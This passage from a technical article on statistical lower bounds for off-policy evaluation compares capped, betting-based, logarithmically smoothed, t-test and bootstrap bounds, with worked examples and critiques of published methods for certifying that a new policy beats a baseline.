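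1. Set aside a twentieth of the trajectories, taking the same share from each behaviour policy.
2. For each possible cap, use the capped mean and variance in that twentieth to predict the bound that the other nineteen twentieths would give.
3. Keep the cap with the highest prediction, but never go below 1, since the true value can't exceed 1.
4. Compute the bound from the nineteen twentieths alone.

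A poor choice of cap makes the bound looser but does not invalidate it. A team that tried many caps on the final data and kept the highest bound would lose this guarantee, because the highest of many bounds exceeds the policy's true performance more often than any single one does. Thomas and colleagues call their selection scheme ad hoc and suggest adapting the share of data it uses.

They compared the four bounds on a simplified Mountain Car problem with episodes of 20 steps. From 100,000 trajectories, the average weighted return was 0.191. The 95% lower bounds were:

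| Bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped (Theorem 1) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, and the best cap was around 100, which makes the range term only about 0.009. Anderson's bound sets roughly the top 430 trajectories to zero, which removes most of the average. The two negative figures depend almost entirely on the largest possible return. Either one implies a value of about 1.5 billion for it, but the paper's text gives $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. The table comes from one log, so it shows how tight the bounds are but not how often they fail.

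Capping works well on Mountain Car because extreme returns are possible but contribute little to the average that a log of this size can measure. In the small example, B's successes contribute 0.56 of the mean of 0.66, and each unit taken off the cap lowers the mean by 0.07. Capping helps there only with fewer than about 290 episodes, which is far too few to certify anything. The team would do better to set the cap at 8, which it knows from the two policies, and keep the twentieth of the data it would otherwise use to choose the cap.

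Capping the weights does not solve the problem in the version with ten decisions per episode either. Trajectories with weights of about 30 million or more account for 39% of the target policy's value, and a cap far below that level puts the capped mean below the baseline. With ordinary importance sampling (IS), the capped bound would need billions of trajectories.

### From the bound to a certified failure rate

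To find the smallest δ at which a log still certifies the policy, the team sets the lower bound equal to the baseline and solves for δ. With $z=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}$, the capped bound gives a quadratic equation:

$$\frac{7c}{3(n-1)}\,z^2+s_Y\sqrt{\frac2n}\;z-(\bar Y-V_0)=0 .$$

If $\bar Y$ exceeds the baseline, the equation has one positive root $z^*$, and the certified failure rate is $2e^{-z^{*2}}$, capped at 1. Otherwise, the log can't be used to certify the new policy at any confidence level.

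Suppose the small example has 3,000 episodes in the usual proportions, with the cap at 8. The root is 2.14 and the certified failure rate 2.0%. With 1,000 episodes it would be 43%, and with 5,000 about 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality is even easier to invert:

$$\delta=\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n(\bar X-V_0)^2}{M^2}\right),$$

which gives 16% for the same 3,000 episodes.

The team may not look at both figures and then report the lower one, because that would again be picking the best of several bounds after the fact. It has to choose the inequality beforehand, or run two inequalities at δ/2 each and accept the policy if either passes.

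### Estimates that can be negative

The capped bound requires non-negative numbers, but in the small example a DR estimate can be as low as −4.94 even with a perfect model. As with negative returns, the fix is to add a constant $h$ to every estimate, compute the bound, and then subtract $h$. The constant must be large enough to make the estimate non-negative for every trajectory that could occur, so it has to be calculated from the possible weights, rewards and model predictions. The lowest estimate in the log can't be used to set $h$, because a rarer trajectory could have a lower estimate.

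The shift doesn't affect the uncapped inequalities, which depend only on the range and the variance, but it weakens the capped one. After the shift, the estimates cluster around $h$ plus the policy's value, so a useful cap can't be much lower than $h$. With ten decisions per episode, returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a perfect model, the lowest possible DR estimate is about −86 million, reached when the behaviour policy picks B ten times and B fails every time. An offset of that size brings back the enormous range that capping was meant to remove.

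*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies the capped bound to DR estimates for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Its Lemma 1 gives the offset as $L(R_{\max}+2V_{\max})$, where $L$ is the episode length, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value. In the small example all three are 1, so the offset is 3. Adding it to the estimate of −4.94 gives −1.94, which is still negative, so the lemma fails. The proof in the supplement assumes that every cumulative importance weight lies between 0 and 1. That can't be true in general, because the weights average 1, so some must exceed 1 unless the two policies are the same.

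A correct offset for one decision is the largest possible value of $\rho\,\hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s)$, which is 4.94 here. If rewards and predictions are never negative, a simpler and still safe offset is the largest weight times the largest prediction.

In two of their three test problems, Zorzi and colleagues also limited the estimates to a plausible range to reduce variance. If the limits apply to each trajectory's estimate, the upper limit is harmless because it works like a cap, but the lower limit raises the average and can invalidate the bound.

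The outdated model predicts that B succeeds 70% of the time, but B now succeeds only 30% of the time. Without clipping, the DR estimates still average the true 0.34, because the estimates of −4.94 for failures of B correct the model's overprediction. Clipping every estimate to between 0 and 1 raises the average to 0.62, well above the current policy's 0.48. With enough data, the new policy is then almost certain to pass even though it is worse.

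Zorzi and colleagues report that their method never returned an unreliable policy when they used the capped bound. They did 10 or 20 simulated runs for each data size and behaviour policy. This is encouraging for those problems, but it doesn't replace the missing step in the proof.

A better way to avoid very negative estimates is to cap the model's prediction $\hat Q(s,a)$ at $k/\rho(s,a)$ for some constant $k$. DR is unbiased for any prediction fixed in advance, so the cap doesn't change the estimate's average. If rewards and predictions are never negative, the cap also keeps a one-decision estimate from falling below $-k$. But a small $k$ loses much of the variance reduction. With $k=1$ in the small example, the prediction for B drops from 0.7 to 0.125, and the estimate behaves much like plain IS.

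### A bound for weighted importance sampling

WIS does not produce an independent number for each trajectory, so none of these inequalities applies to it. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) derived an exact bound for WIS in problems with one decision per episode. Their bound depends on how far the estimate could move if one episode were replaced by a newly drawn one. An episode's influence is limited by its share of the total weight, which never exceeds 1, so the weights themselves do not need an upper limit.

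Let $q_k$ be episode $k$'s share of the total weight, and $q'_k$ the share that a replacement episode would have in its place. The variance term is

$$S=\sum_k \mathbb E\big[(q_k+q'_k)^2\big],$$

where the average is over everything except the logged situations and the first $k$ weights. Let $U$ be the average of $S$ over all the actions the behaviour policy might have taken in those situations. With $x=\ln(2/\delta)$, the bound is

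$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \kappa\left(\hat V_{\text{WIS}}-\sqrt{2(S+U)\Big(x+\tfrac12\ln\big(1+\tfrac SU\big)\Big)}\right)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}} ,$$

with negative results counted as zero. The factor $\kappa$, at most 1, pays for the bias of WIS. It equals 1 when the two policies coincide and falls as they move apart. The team computes $S$, $U$ and $\kappa$ by simulation, drawing new actions from the behaviour policy in each logged situation, so it must be able to query that policy.

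The theorem also assumes that in every situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, as in classification, where only one label is correct. The small example violates this assumption because A and B each succeed at random. Even if we ignored that, the formula would need about 14,500 episodes, three times as many as Hoeffding's inequality. The method is meant for heavy-tailed weights and helps little when weights are at most 8. In tests on synthetic and real data, Kuzborskij and colleagues found that it gave tighter bounds than its main competitors and chose better policies.

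Implementations of the bound should be based on the theorem rather than the published algorithm, which averages only the square of the first share, $q_k$. In the small example, this would make the main part of the margin about a third narrower than the theorem allows.

### Betting against a low value

The tightest exact bounds now come from an argument about gambling. To test whether the policy's value could be as low as $v$, imagine a ticket for each episode that costs $v$ and pays $X_i$. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, puts a fraction $\beta$ of it into tickets each time and keeps the rest as cash. Her wealth after $n$ episodes is

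$$W_n(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\beta+\beta\,\frac{X_i}{v}\Big).$$

If the true value is $v$ or less, the tickets are worth no more than they cost, so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that her wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most δ. At δ = 5%, the team can reject $v$ and everything below it if her wealth reaches 20. The lower bound is the smallest $v$ not rejected.

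This bound requires only that the estimates be non-negative and that the gambler choose each stake before seeing the episode it applies to. It does not need an upper bound on the importance weights.

With $v=0.52$ and a stake of 2.35%, each success of B multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.338, each success of A by 0.987 and each failure by 0.977. Her wealth is 17.7 after 1,000 typical episodes and reaches 20 at about 1,040. At 1,000 episodes the lower bound is 0.517, compared with 0.418 for empirical Bernstein and 0.350 for Hoeffding. With the perfect DR model, shifted by 4.94 and with a stake of 40%, she rules out the baseline value at about 520 episodes. The certified failure rate is 1 divided by the wealth at $v=V_0$. For 1,000 typical episodes with IS, it is 5.6%, compared with 43% from the capped bound.

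These figures are optimistic because we chose the stakes knowing the true success rates. The IS version would need about 1,350 episodes with half the stake and about 3,900 with double the stake. Any stake fixed in advance is valid, so a team can choose one on held-out data, just as it would choose a cap.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). In their comparisons, the betting intervals adapted to both small variance and skewed data. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting, with particular rules for setting the stakes. These intervals are looser because their stakes are less effective.

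*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to choose a stake. Its method divides the initial money among all possible fixed stakes and lets each portion grow or shrink, a strategy that the information theorist Thomas Cover proposed for investing in stocks. A version that is quicker to compute takes the wealth of the best stake in hindsight and divides it by $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$, where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. In the small example, this penalty raises the requirement from 1,040 to about 2,610 episodes, slightly more than empirical Bernstein needs, and from 520 to about 1,230 with the perfect DR model. The advantage is that the method requires no tuning and no upper limit on the weights.

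Ryu and colleagues also prove how fast the bound closes in on the true value. With $\mu$ for that value and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the weighted returns, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than the larger of

$$\sqrt{\frac{48\,\sigma^2F}{n}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{12\,\mu F}{n},\qquad F=\ln\frac{\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}}{\delta^2}.$$

The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for returns with no upper limit. The constants are too large for planning. At 1,000 episodes in the small example, the limit on the gap is 1.4, which is more than the whole range of possible values. The result does show that the margin depends on the variance and shrinks at nearly the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

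Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, let the gambler place a second bet, on the importance weights themselves. Since the weights average 1, this bet can't gain money on average either, but it can offset losses that arise only because the log happens to contain too many or too few uses of B. The wealth is multiplied at each episode by

$$1+\lambda_1(w_i-1)+\lambda_2(w_ir_i-v) .$$

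A team with a good reward model can reduce the variance further by replacing $w_ir_i$ with the episode's DR estimate. The MOPE algorithm learns both stakes from earlier episodes and does a constant amount of computation per episode. It needs an upper limit on the weights so that no outcome can bankrupt the gambler. If the data are a fixed batch, the result depends on the order of the episodes. Averaging the wealth over several random orders removes most of this dependence and keeps the bound valid.

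### Watching the log while it grows

All the inequalities before the betting bounds assume a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose the new policy's lower bound falls just short of the baseline, so the team collects more data and tests again. The final sample size then depends on the results, and the probability of accepting a worse policy in at least one test can exceed δ. Ten tests at δ = 5% could raise it to as much as 50%, though the true figure is lower because the tests share data. Dividing δ by ten restores the guarantee, but with Hoeffding's inequality the small example would then need 8,650 episodes instead of 4,890.

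A confidence sequence gives a lower bound $L_n$ after every episode such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{for some } n,\ L_n>V(\pi)\big)\le\delta .$$

Because "for some $n$" is inside the probability, the team can check the bound after any number of episodes and stop whenever it likes. The betting bounds already have this property, since Ville's inequality applies to the gambler's wealth at all times simultaneously. The figure of 1,040 episodes above already accounts for checking after every episode.

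Karampatziakis and colleagues use such bounds for what they call gated deployment. The new policy stays in staging while the current one keeps serving users and producing logs, and it takes over only when the data reject the hypothesis that the current policy is better.

Real systems often update the behaviour policy during logging. The bounds in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) allow this, provided the system records the probabilities and each update uses only earlier data. They remain exact even if the largest weight is unknown or infinite. In the paper's example, a trial assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients but 1/1000 to a small high-risk group. Most of the weights for the new treatment are 5, but a bound based on the largest possible weight would have to allow for 1,000. The paper's margins depend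 instead on the observed variance.

The bounds also apply when the policy's value changes over time, but they then cover its average value so far, which may be a poor guide to next month. They don't apply to some logging policies, such as "upper confidence bound" algorithms, which always take the action that currently looks most promising. Every other action has zero probability at that moment, so the support condition fails.

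These papers study single decisions. The basic wealth argument also applies to longer episodes if each $X_i$ is the weighted return of a whole trajectory, but the weights still have huge variance.

### Logarithmic smoothing

A cap treats all returns above $c$ alike. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024), Sakhi and colleagues replaced the cap with a logarithm, which shrinks returns more as they grow. Each weighted return $X_i$ enters the estimate as $\ln(1+\lambda X_i)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant fixed in advance. With $\lambda=0.041$, a return of 8 counts as 6.9 and a return of a million counts as about 260.

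A lower bound follows in two lines. The average of $1+\lambda X_i$ is at most $1+\lambda V(\pi)$, so by Markov's inequality the product of these factors exceeds $(1+\lambda V(\pi))^n/\delta$ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1+\lambda V)\le\lambda V$, we get

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1{\lambda n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(1+\lambda X_i)-\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

This is the betting bound with a fixed stake, made slightly looser by the last step. In the small example it needs about 1,140 episodes with the best $\lambda$, compared with 1,040 for the betting bound. The bound stays valid if each $\ln(1+\lambda X_i)$ in the sum is replaced by something that never exceeds it. Ryu and colleagues use this in a policy-learning method they call freezing, which counts a weighted return as zero when $\lambda X_i$ exceeds 1.

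This simplicity is useful when there are many candidates. The penalty $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$ is the same for all of them, so the policy with the highest smoothed estimate also has the highest lower bound, and the team can find it without calculating variances. Sakhi and colleagues show that this policy performs nearly as well as the best candidate if the logs cover the best candidate's actions, even if they cover the other candidates' actions poorly.

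The drawback is that the best $\lambda$ depends on facts about the returns that the team doesn't know. The proven accuracy also depends on the mean square of the weighted returns, whereas the betting bound of Ryu and colleagues depends on the variance. This makes little difference in the small example, where the mean square is 4.50 and the variance is 4.07. It matters more when the two policies are similar and nearly every return is high, because the mean square then stays large while the variance is small.

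*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies two further limits in the version of the 2024 bound that covers learned policies. That version assumes a single batch of logs, so a team can't retrain on all its past data when a new batch arrives. Its variance-like term also doesn't vanish, even if the logging policy is already the best possible. The paper changes the objective and the estimator to address both limits.

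Ryu and colleagues tested three of these bounds as ways to choose among 48 policies. They turned three classification data sets into logged decisions, used three data sizes for each, and repeated every experiment 50 times at δ = 10%. The betting bound was either the best selector or statistically indistinguishable from the best in all nine cases. With 1% of the PenDigits data, the policy it selected improved on a policy trained by plain importance weighting by 44% on average, compared with 41% for empirical Bernstein and 35% for logarithmic smoothing. With all the data, the three improvements were between 3% and 4%. The experiment measured the quality of the selected policies but not how often each bound exceeded a policy's true value.

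## Student's t-test and the bootstrap

Approximate bounds need less data than exact ones because they assume more about the distribution of the sample average. Student's t-test treats this average as normally distributed, while the bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the logged data. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both among the standard ways to build off-policy confidence intervals.

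### The t bound

The one-sided bound is the average minus a multiple of its estimated standard error:

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} .$$

The multiplier is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. At δ = 5% it is 1.73 for 20 episodes and about 1.645 for several hundred. The formula doesn't include the largest possible weight. In the small example, the margin shrinks to 0.14 at about 562 episodes with ordinary importance sampling (IS) and about 187 with the doubly robust (DR) estimator and a perfect model.

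The theorem behind the bound requires the average of the weighted returns to be exactly normal, which is impossible when those returns can't fall below zero. If their variance is finite, the average becomes nearly normal as the log grows. How much data this takes depends mainly on skewness, which is positive when the distribution's long tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side.

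The common advice that 30 observations are enough, which Thomas mentions, is inadequate according to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014). For an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, Hesterberg finds that a 95% t interval needs about 5,000 observations before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%. With 1,664 telephone repair times, the interval was too low 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%, and reducing that excess to 0.25 percentage points would have taken about 16 times as much data.

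A standard approximation shows how skewness affects the one-sided bound at δ = 5%:

$$\Pr(\text{the bound exceeds the true value})\ \approx\ 0.05-0.11\times\frac{\text{skewness}}{\sqrt n} .$$

The IS estimates in the small example have a skewness of 3.4, so at 562 episodes the test's true error rate is about 3.5%. Getting within half a percentage point of the nominal 5% would take about 5,500 episodes. Because the true rate is below 5% here, the test remains safe and only loses some power.

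### Resampling the log

The bootstrap treats the log as a stand-in for the process that produced it. Draw $n$ estimates from the log at random, with replacement, and average them. Repeating this many times shows roughly how much the average would vary from one log to another. The simplest lower bound is the 5th percentile of those resampled averages. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, BCa for short, adjusts which percentile to use:

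1. Draw 2,000 resamples, compute the average of each, and sort these averages.
2. Find the fraction of them that lie below the original average $\bar X$, and convert it to a normal quantile: $z_0=\Phi^{-1}(\text{fraction})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the bias correction, and it is zero if the fraction is one half.
3. Leave out one estimate at a time and average the rest, which gives $y_1,\dots,y_n$ with mean $\bar y$. Compute
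$$a=\frac{\sum_i(\bar y-y_i)^3}{6\left[\sum_i(\bar y-y_i)^2\right]^{3/2}} ,$$
which for an average is the sample skewness divided by $6\sqrt n$. This is the "acceleration".
4. With $z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$, compute
$$z_L=z_0-\frac{z-z_0}{1+a(z-z_0)} .$$
5. Return the resampled average at the percentile $\Phi(z_L)$, interpolating between neighbours if necessary.

If $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, the last step gives the ordinary 5th percentile, the 100th of the 2,000 sorted averages. In the small example with 562 IS estimates, BCa would typically choose about the 124th, which raises the bound a little. With 187 DR estimates, whose long tail is on the low side, it would choose about the 70th. (The last line of the pseudocode that Thomas and colleagues print starts the interpolation from $\bar X$. It should start from the sorted average just below the chosen percentile.)

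Thomas and colleagues tested how often three 95% lower bounds exceed a known mean. They drew between 20 and 2,000 samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose mean is 100, computed the bounds, and repeated this 100,000 times. The exact capped bound never exceeded the mean. The t bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa stayed near 5% throughout. Thomas later reran the test with a million repetitions, starting from five samples, and found that BCa's error rate was above 5%, though close to it for most sample sizes.

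This is good evidence that both methods work on mildly skewed data, but importance-weighted returns can be far more skewed. The gamma distribution has a skewness of 1.4, compared with 3.4 for one decision in the small example and about 96,000 for ten. With continuous actions, if the target policy shifts the mean of a normally distributed dose by one standard deviation, the weights follow a log-normal distribution with a skewness of 6.2. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) shows that averages of 80 draws from a log-normal distribution of this shape are still visibly skewed. The gamma distribution also has its long tail on the high side, which makes the t bound conservative.

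*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) tested two-sided intervals. On exponential data, the t interval and BCa both contained the true mean significantly less often than they should, while the bootstrap t fell only slightly short. The bootstrap t computes a t statistic for each resample and uses their 95th percentile as the multiplier in the t bound. *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis* (2010) likewise finds that with skewed data the bootstrap approximates the error rate of a t-type test better than the normal distribution does.

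Unlike the t-test, BCa can bound statistics other than a plain average. To use it with weighted importance sampling (WIS), the team recomputes the WIS estimate on every resample. It should do the same in the leave-one-out step, where Thomas's pseudocode still takes plain averages. On his grid task, BCa with per-step WIS gave the tightest bounds of all the methods he tried. However, BCa doesn't remove the bias that pulls both forms of WIS towards the behaviour policy's value. When the target policy was worse than the behaviour policy and there were few trajectories, the error rate was far above 5%, and for one pair of policies even the average lower bound exceeded the true value. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) also reports that bootstrap intervals around WIS inherit its bias and lose coverage as the WIS error grows.

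Thomas calls the result concerning but not damning, because the bound seldom exceeded the larger of the two policies' values. This is somewhat reassuring for a team that uses the behaviour policy's value as its baseline. But he ran only 100 trials per setting, so an observed rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

### When the rare outcomes are harms

When a few episodes have very large weighted gains, the distribution has a long upper tail, and sampling errors favour the current policy. A log with too few of these episodes gives too low an average. It also gives too small a standard error, as Hesterberg points out, but the low average usually keeps the bound below the true value. A log with too many gives too high an average, but it also gives a larger standard error, which widens the margin.

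If the rare large values are harms, the same mechanism makes the bound too high, because a log with too few harms gives an average that is too high and a margin that is too narrow.

In an extreme case, A never does harm, B always does, and each harm scores −1. The behaviour policy still picks B 10% of the time and the target policy 80%, so their values are −0.1 and −0.8. The chance that 20 logged episodes contain no B is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Every return is zero in that case, and so are the average and the standard deviation. The t bound is therefore 0, which is above the baseline of −0.1, and the team adopts a policy that does eight times as much harm. The failure rate is 12%, although the team allowed only 5%.

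Rarer harms are even easier to miss. If B does harm in only a tenth of its uses, the values are −0.01 and −0.08, and a log of 20 episodes contains no harm with probability 82%. It takes 299 episodes to bring that probability below 5%. BCa doesn't help, because resampling a log without harms never produces a harm, and its formula for $a$ becomes zero divided by zero.

*On the T-test* (2020) proves a general version of this result. It uses a variable with only two possible values, like harm and no harm here, to show that no limit on the t statistic holds uniformly across distributions. For any number of episodes, a harm can be rare enough that the log probably misses it, so no sample size makes the t bound safe in every problem.

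One remedy, as with missing support, is to make the returns non-negative before weighting them. Adding 1 to every return makes a harmless episode count as 1 and a harmful one as 0. A log without B now gives a weighted average of 0.22, far below the shifted baseline of 0.99, because the missing B episodes lower the target policy's estimate. With 20 episodes and B doing harm in a tenth of its uses, the t-test accepts the bad policy in about 0.7% of logs instead of 82%. However, the shift makes the variance nearly eight times as large, so the same margin requires nearly eight times as many episodes. For an upper bound, Thomas similarly advises negating and shifting the returns before weighting them.

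The shift works because B's large weights now multiply good outcomes as well as bad ones. But if the two policies are almost identical, all the weights are close to 1, and the rare harm still forms a lower tail.

DR estimates can have a long lower tail even when the returns are non-negative. With the perfect model, a failure of B contributes −4.94 and a success 3.06, which gives a skewness of −2.7. At the 187 episodes that the t bound appears to need, the bound exceeds the true value in about 7.5% of logs. It takes about 3,600 episodes to bring that rate within half a percentage point of 5%. Much of DR's apparent advantage over IS with this bound therefore comes from a higher failure rate.

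A poor model makes this much worse. The outdated model predicts a 70% success rate for B, but the true rate is now 30%, so the current policy is worth 0.48 and the target policy 0.34. If a log of 20 episodes contains no failures of B, nothing corrects the model's prediction of 0.66 for the target policy, and the t-test accepts it. This happens in 23% of logs. With IS, the same t-test accepts the target policy in well below 1% of logs.

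Long episodes add extreme weights to this problem. Suppose each episode has ten decisions, the return is minus the number of failures, and B always fails. The current policy is worth −5.5 and the target policy −9. In 86% of logs with 1,000 episodes, no episode uses B more than five times, so no weight exceeds 18. The IS estimate is then close to zero, the computed standard error is small, and the t-test accepts the worse policy. If the team instead counted successes, which are never negative, the same lack of informative episodes would lead it to keep the current policy.

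### Whether an approximate bound is good enough

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) call algorithms with approximate bounds "quasi-Seldonian" and reserve "Seldonian" for those that actually satisfy the stated limit on failures. "Quasi-Seldonian" is close in meaning to the earlier term "semi-safe". A quasi-Seldonian algorithm should have a failure rate below or approximately equal to δ on most problems. Thomas and colleagues also ask researchers to state clearly any false assumptions they make, since a user might otherwise rely on an algorithm whose assumptions are badly wrong for the application. The paper's insulin-dosing algorithm is itself quasi-Seldonian.

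The main argument for approximate bounds is that exact ones can require an impractical amount of data, because they have to hold for almost any distribution. The gamma test supports this, since a 95% bound that never fails in a million trials is far looser than that distribution requires. Thomas and colleagues add that drift makes even the exact bound approximate, and that treating the average as normally distributed may be a minor error in comparison. They also note that medical researchers routinely use BCa, even when the stakes are high.

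Pointing out that other assumptions are also false seems to me a weak defence, because the errors can add up, and drift doesn't make a missing harm less dangerous. A team can look for drift by comparing weekly estimates, but it can't use the log to find a harm that never occurred in it. The medical precedent is only partly relevant, because each patient counts about equally in an ordinary clinical average, while an importance-weighted average can depend on a handful of episodes.

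Metelli and colleagues object to the t-test because its bound relies on a variance estimated from the same erratic weights as the average. With ten decisions per episode, returns that count successes and 1,000 episodes, the true standard error of IS is about 2,500. The standard error estimated from a typical log is about 0.1, because the log contains none of the episodes responsible for almost all of the variance. The t-test's margin is therefore least reliable where the weights are heaviest. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) notes more generally that neither the t interval nor the bootstrap guarantees its stated coverage, and that the t interval is sometimes too tight.

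Later methods often keep the normal approximation. *PERRY* (2025), which supplements logged data with synthetic trajectories, proves that one of its intervals is valid as the amount of data grows, even if the model generating those trajectories is wrong. For small samples, it suggests replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation of normal data but does not correct for skewness. At 20 episodes, this widens the one-sided 95% margin by only 5%. Another variant, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), builds its bootstrap on a learned model.

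Software can make it easy to forget that the t-test is approximate. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* searches for a policy on a 3 × 3 grid, using 1,000 episodes, ordinary IS and δ = 5%. It correctly describes its algorithms as quasi-Seldonian because they use the t-test, but after the policy passes, it claims a high-probability guarantee that the policy beats the old one. The old policy's average return is about −0.25, so some returns must be negative, and large weights on those returns can create the kind of long lower tail that makes the t-test unreliable.

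The case for approximate bounds has also weakened as exact ones have improved. In the small example with IS, the t bound needs 562 episodes and Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,890, while the betting bound needs 1,040 with a well-chosen stake and about 2,610 without one. For many teams, a guarantee is worth collecting two to five times as much data. An approximate bound is a poor choice if the purpose is to prevent a rare harm. It is easiest to defend when episodes are short, returns are non-negative, weights are moderate and the log contains plenty of examples of every action that the target policy favours.

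### Checking an approximate bound

Before using the t-test or BCa, the team can count how often each outcome occurs in the data behind the estimate. In the small example, 1,000 episodes contain about 100 uses of B, with 70 successes and 30 failures, so both outcomes are well represented. If the log has no harms in $m$ uses of an action, the harm rate could still be as high as about $3/m$ at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 uses. The team should check whether harms at that rate would put the new policy below the baseline.

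A second check is to plot the resampled averages. Hesterberg warns against dismissing slight skewness in this plot, because averaging has already made the distribution closer to normal and any skewness that remains directly affects the error rate. He recommends also plotting the resampled t statistics, and calculating the effect on the error rate instead of judging it by eye.

The approximation given earlier is a quick way to do that calculation, but sample skewness can't be much larger than $\sqrt n$, however skewed the true distribution is. The estimated error is therefore always within about 11 percentage points of 5%. The true failure rate in the ten-decision case was 86%, so a reassuring result from the formula is weak evidence when the effective sample size is small or the average weight is far from 1.

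When diagnostics warn that the importance weights are unreliable, the bootstrap interval may be unreliable too. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared 95% bootstrap intervals with known true values. For importance weighting, coverage was close to 95% where weighting was safe, but fell to 89% in the settings flagged by the benchmark's screen for fragile estimates.

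The most useful check is a simulation in which the new policy is worth exactly the baseline:

1. Start from the logged situations, action probabilities and weights, and fit a simple model of the outcomes.
2. Adjust the model until the target policy's value equals the baseline. In the small example, this means lowering B's success rate from 70% to 52.5%, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.52. Keep the baseline at 0.52.
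3. Generate new logs of the planned size. Draw the actions afresh from the behaviour policy and recompute the weights, so that some logs contain unusually few uses of B.
4. Apply the complete test to each log and record how often the policy passes.

A policy worth exactly the baseline should pass no more often than δ, because although accepting it is not a mistake, a very slightly worse policy would pass almost as often. In the small example, the pass rate is about 3.5% with IS and 562 episodes. It is a little under 8% with DR, 187 episodes and the model still predicting 70% for B. The team could then lower the nominal δ until the simulated rate falls to 5%, which in the DR case requires a nominal δ a little under 3%. The result is still approximate because it depends on the fitted outcomes.

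The simulation needs enough runs to measure a small error rate. According to a formula that Hesterberg quotes, it takes 5,140 runs to have a 90% chance of estimating an error rate of 5% to within a tenth of its value, and 26,786 runs for an error rate of 1%.

A model fitted to a log without harms will also generate logs without harms. So the team should repeat the simulation with a rare harm added by hand, at a rate the log can't rule out, and again set the policy's value equal to the baseline. If the policy then passes too often, the team should switch to an exact bound or keep the current policy until it has more data.

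## Comparing with the baseline and choosing among candidates

The baseline is usually an estimate. In the small example, the team would get 0.52 by averaging the logged rewards. Thomas and colleagues likewise used an estimate of the initial policy's performance as the baseline in all their policy-improvement experiments. Their guarantee therefore limits the chance of accepting a policy worth less than that estimate, which may differ from the current policy's true value.

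### An estimated baseline

Suppose policies A and B both have a true value of 0.50, and the team estimates the baseline from 100 separate episodes, with a standard error of 0.05. If the team treats that estimate as exact and applies the t bound at δ = 5% to 562 logged episodes, B has a nearly 9% chance of passing under the normal approximation.

One repair is to use SPIN's pair of bounds, a lower bound on the target policy's value and an upper bound on the current policy's, each with failure probability δ/2. This is valid but more conservative than necessary, because splitting δ loosens each bound and adding the two margins allows for both estimates being far off in the unfavorable direction at once.

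It is better to bound the difference directly. Every logged trajectory gives an estimate for both policies, $wR$ for the target policy and plain $R$ for the current one, so the team can subtract them trajectory by trajectory:

$$D_i = w(\tau_i)R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_i)=\big(w(\tau_i)-1\big)R(\tau_i).$$

The mean of $D_i$ is the target policy's value minus the current policy's, and the target policy passes if the lower bound on that mean is at least zero. In the small example, $D_i$ is −0.78 for a success with A, 7 for a success with B, and 0 for a failure. The table shows how many episodes a typical log needs before the t bound reaches the baseline, for the original target policy and for a more cautious one.

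| Treatment of the baseline | Target picks B 80% of the time (gap 0.14) | Target picks B 20% of the time (gap 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Taken as exactly known | 562 | 2,330 |
| Two bounds at δ/2 each | 1,240 | 11,330 |
| One bound on the paired difference | 510 | 510 |

Pairing even beats knowing the baseline exactly. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(wR)+\operatorname{Var}(R)-2\operatorname{Cov}(wR,R),$$

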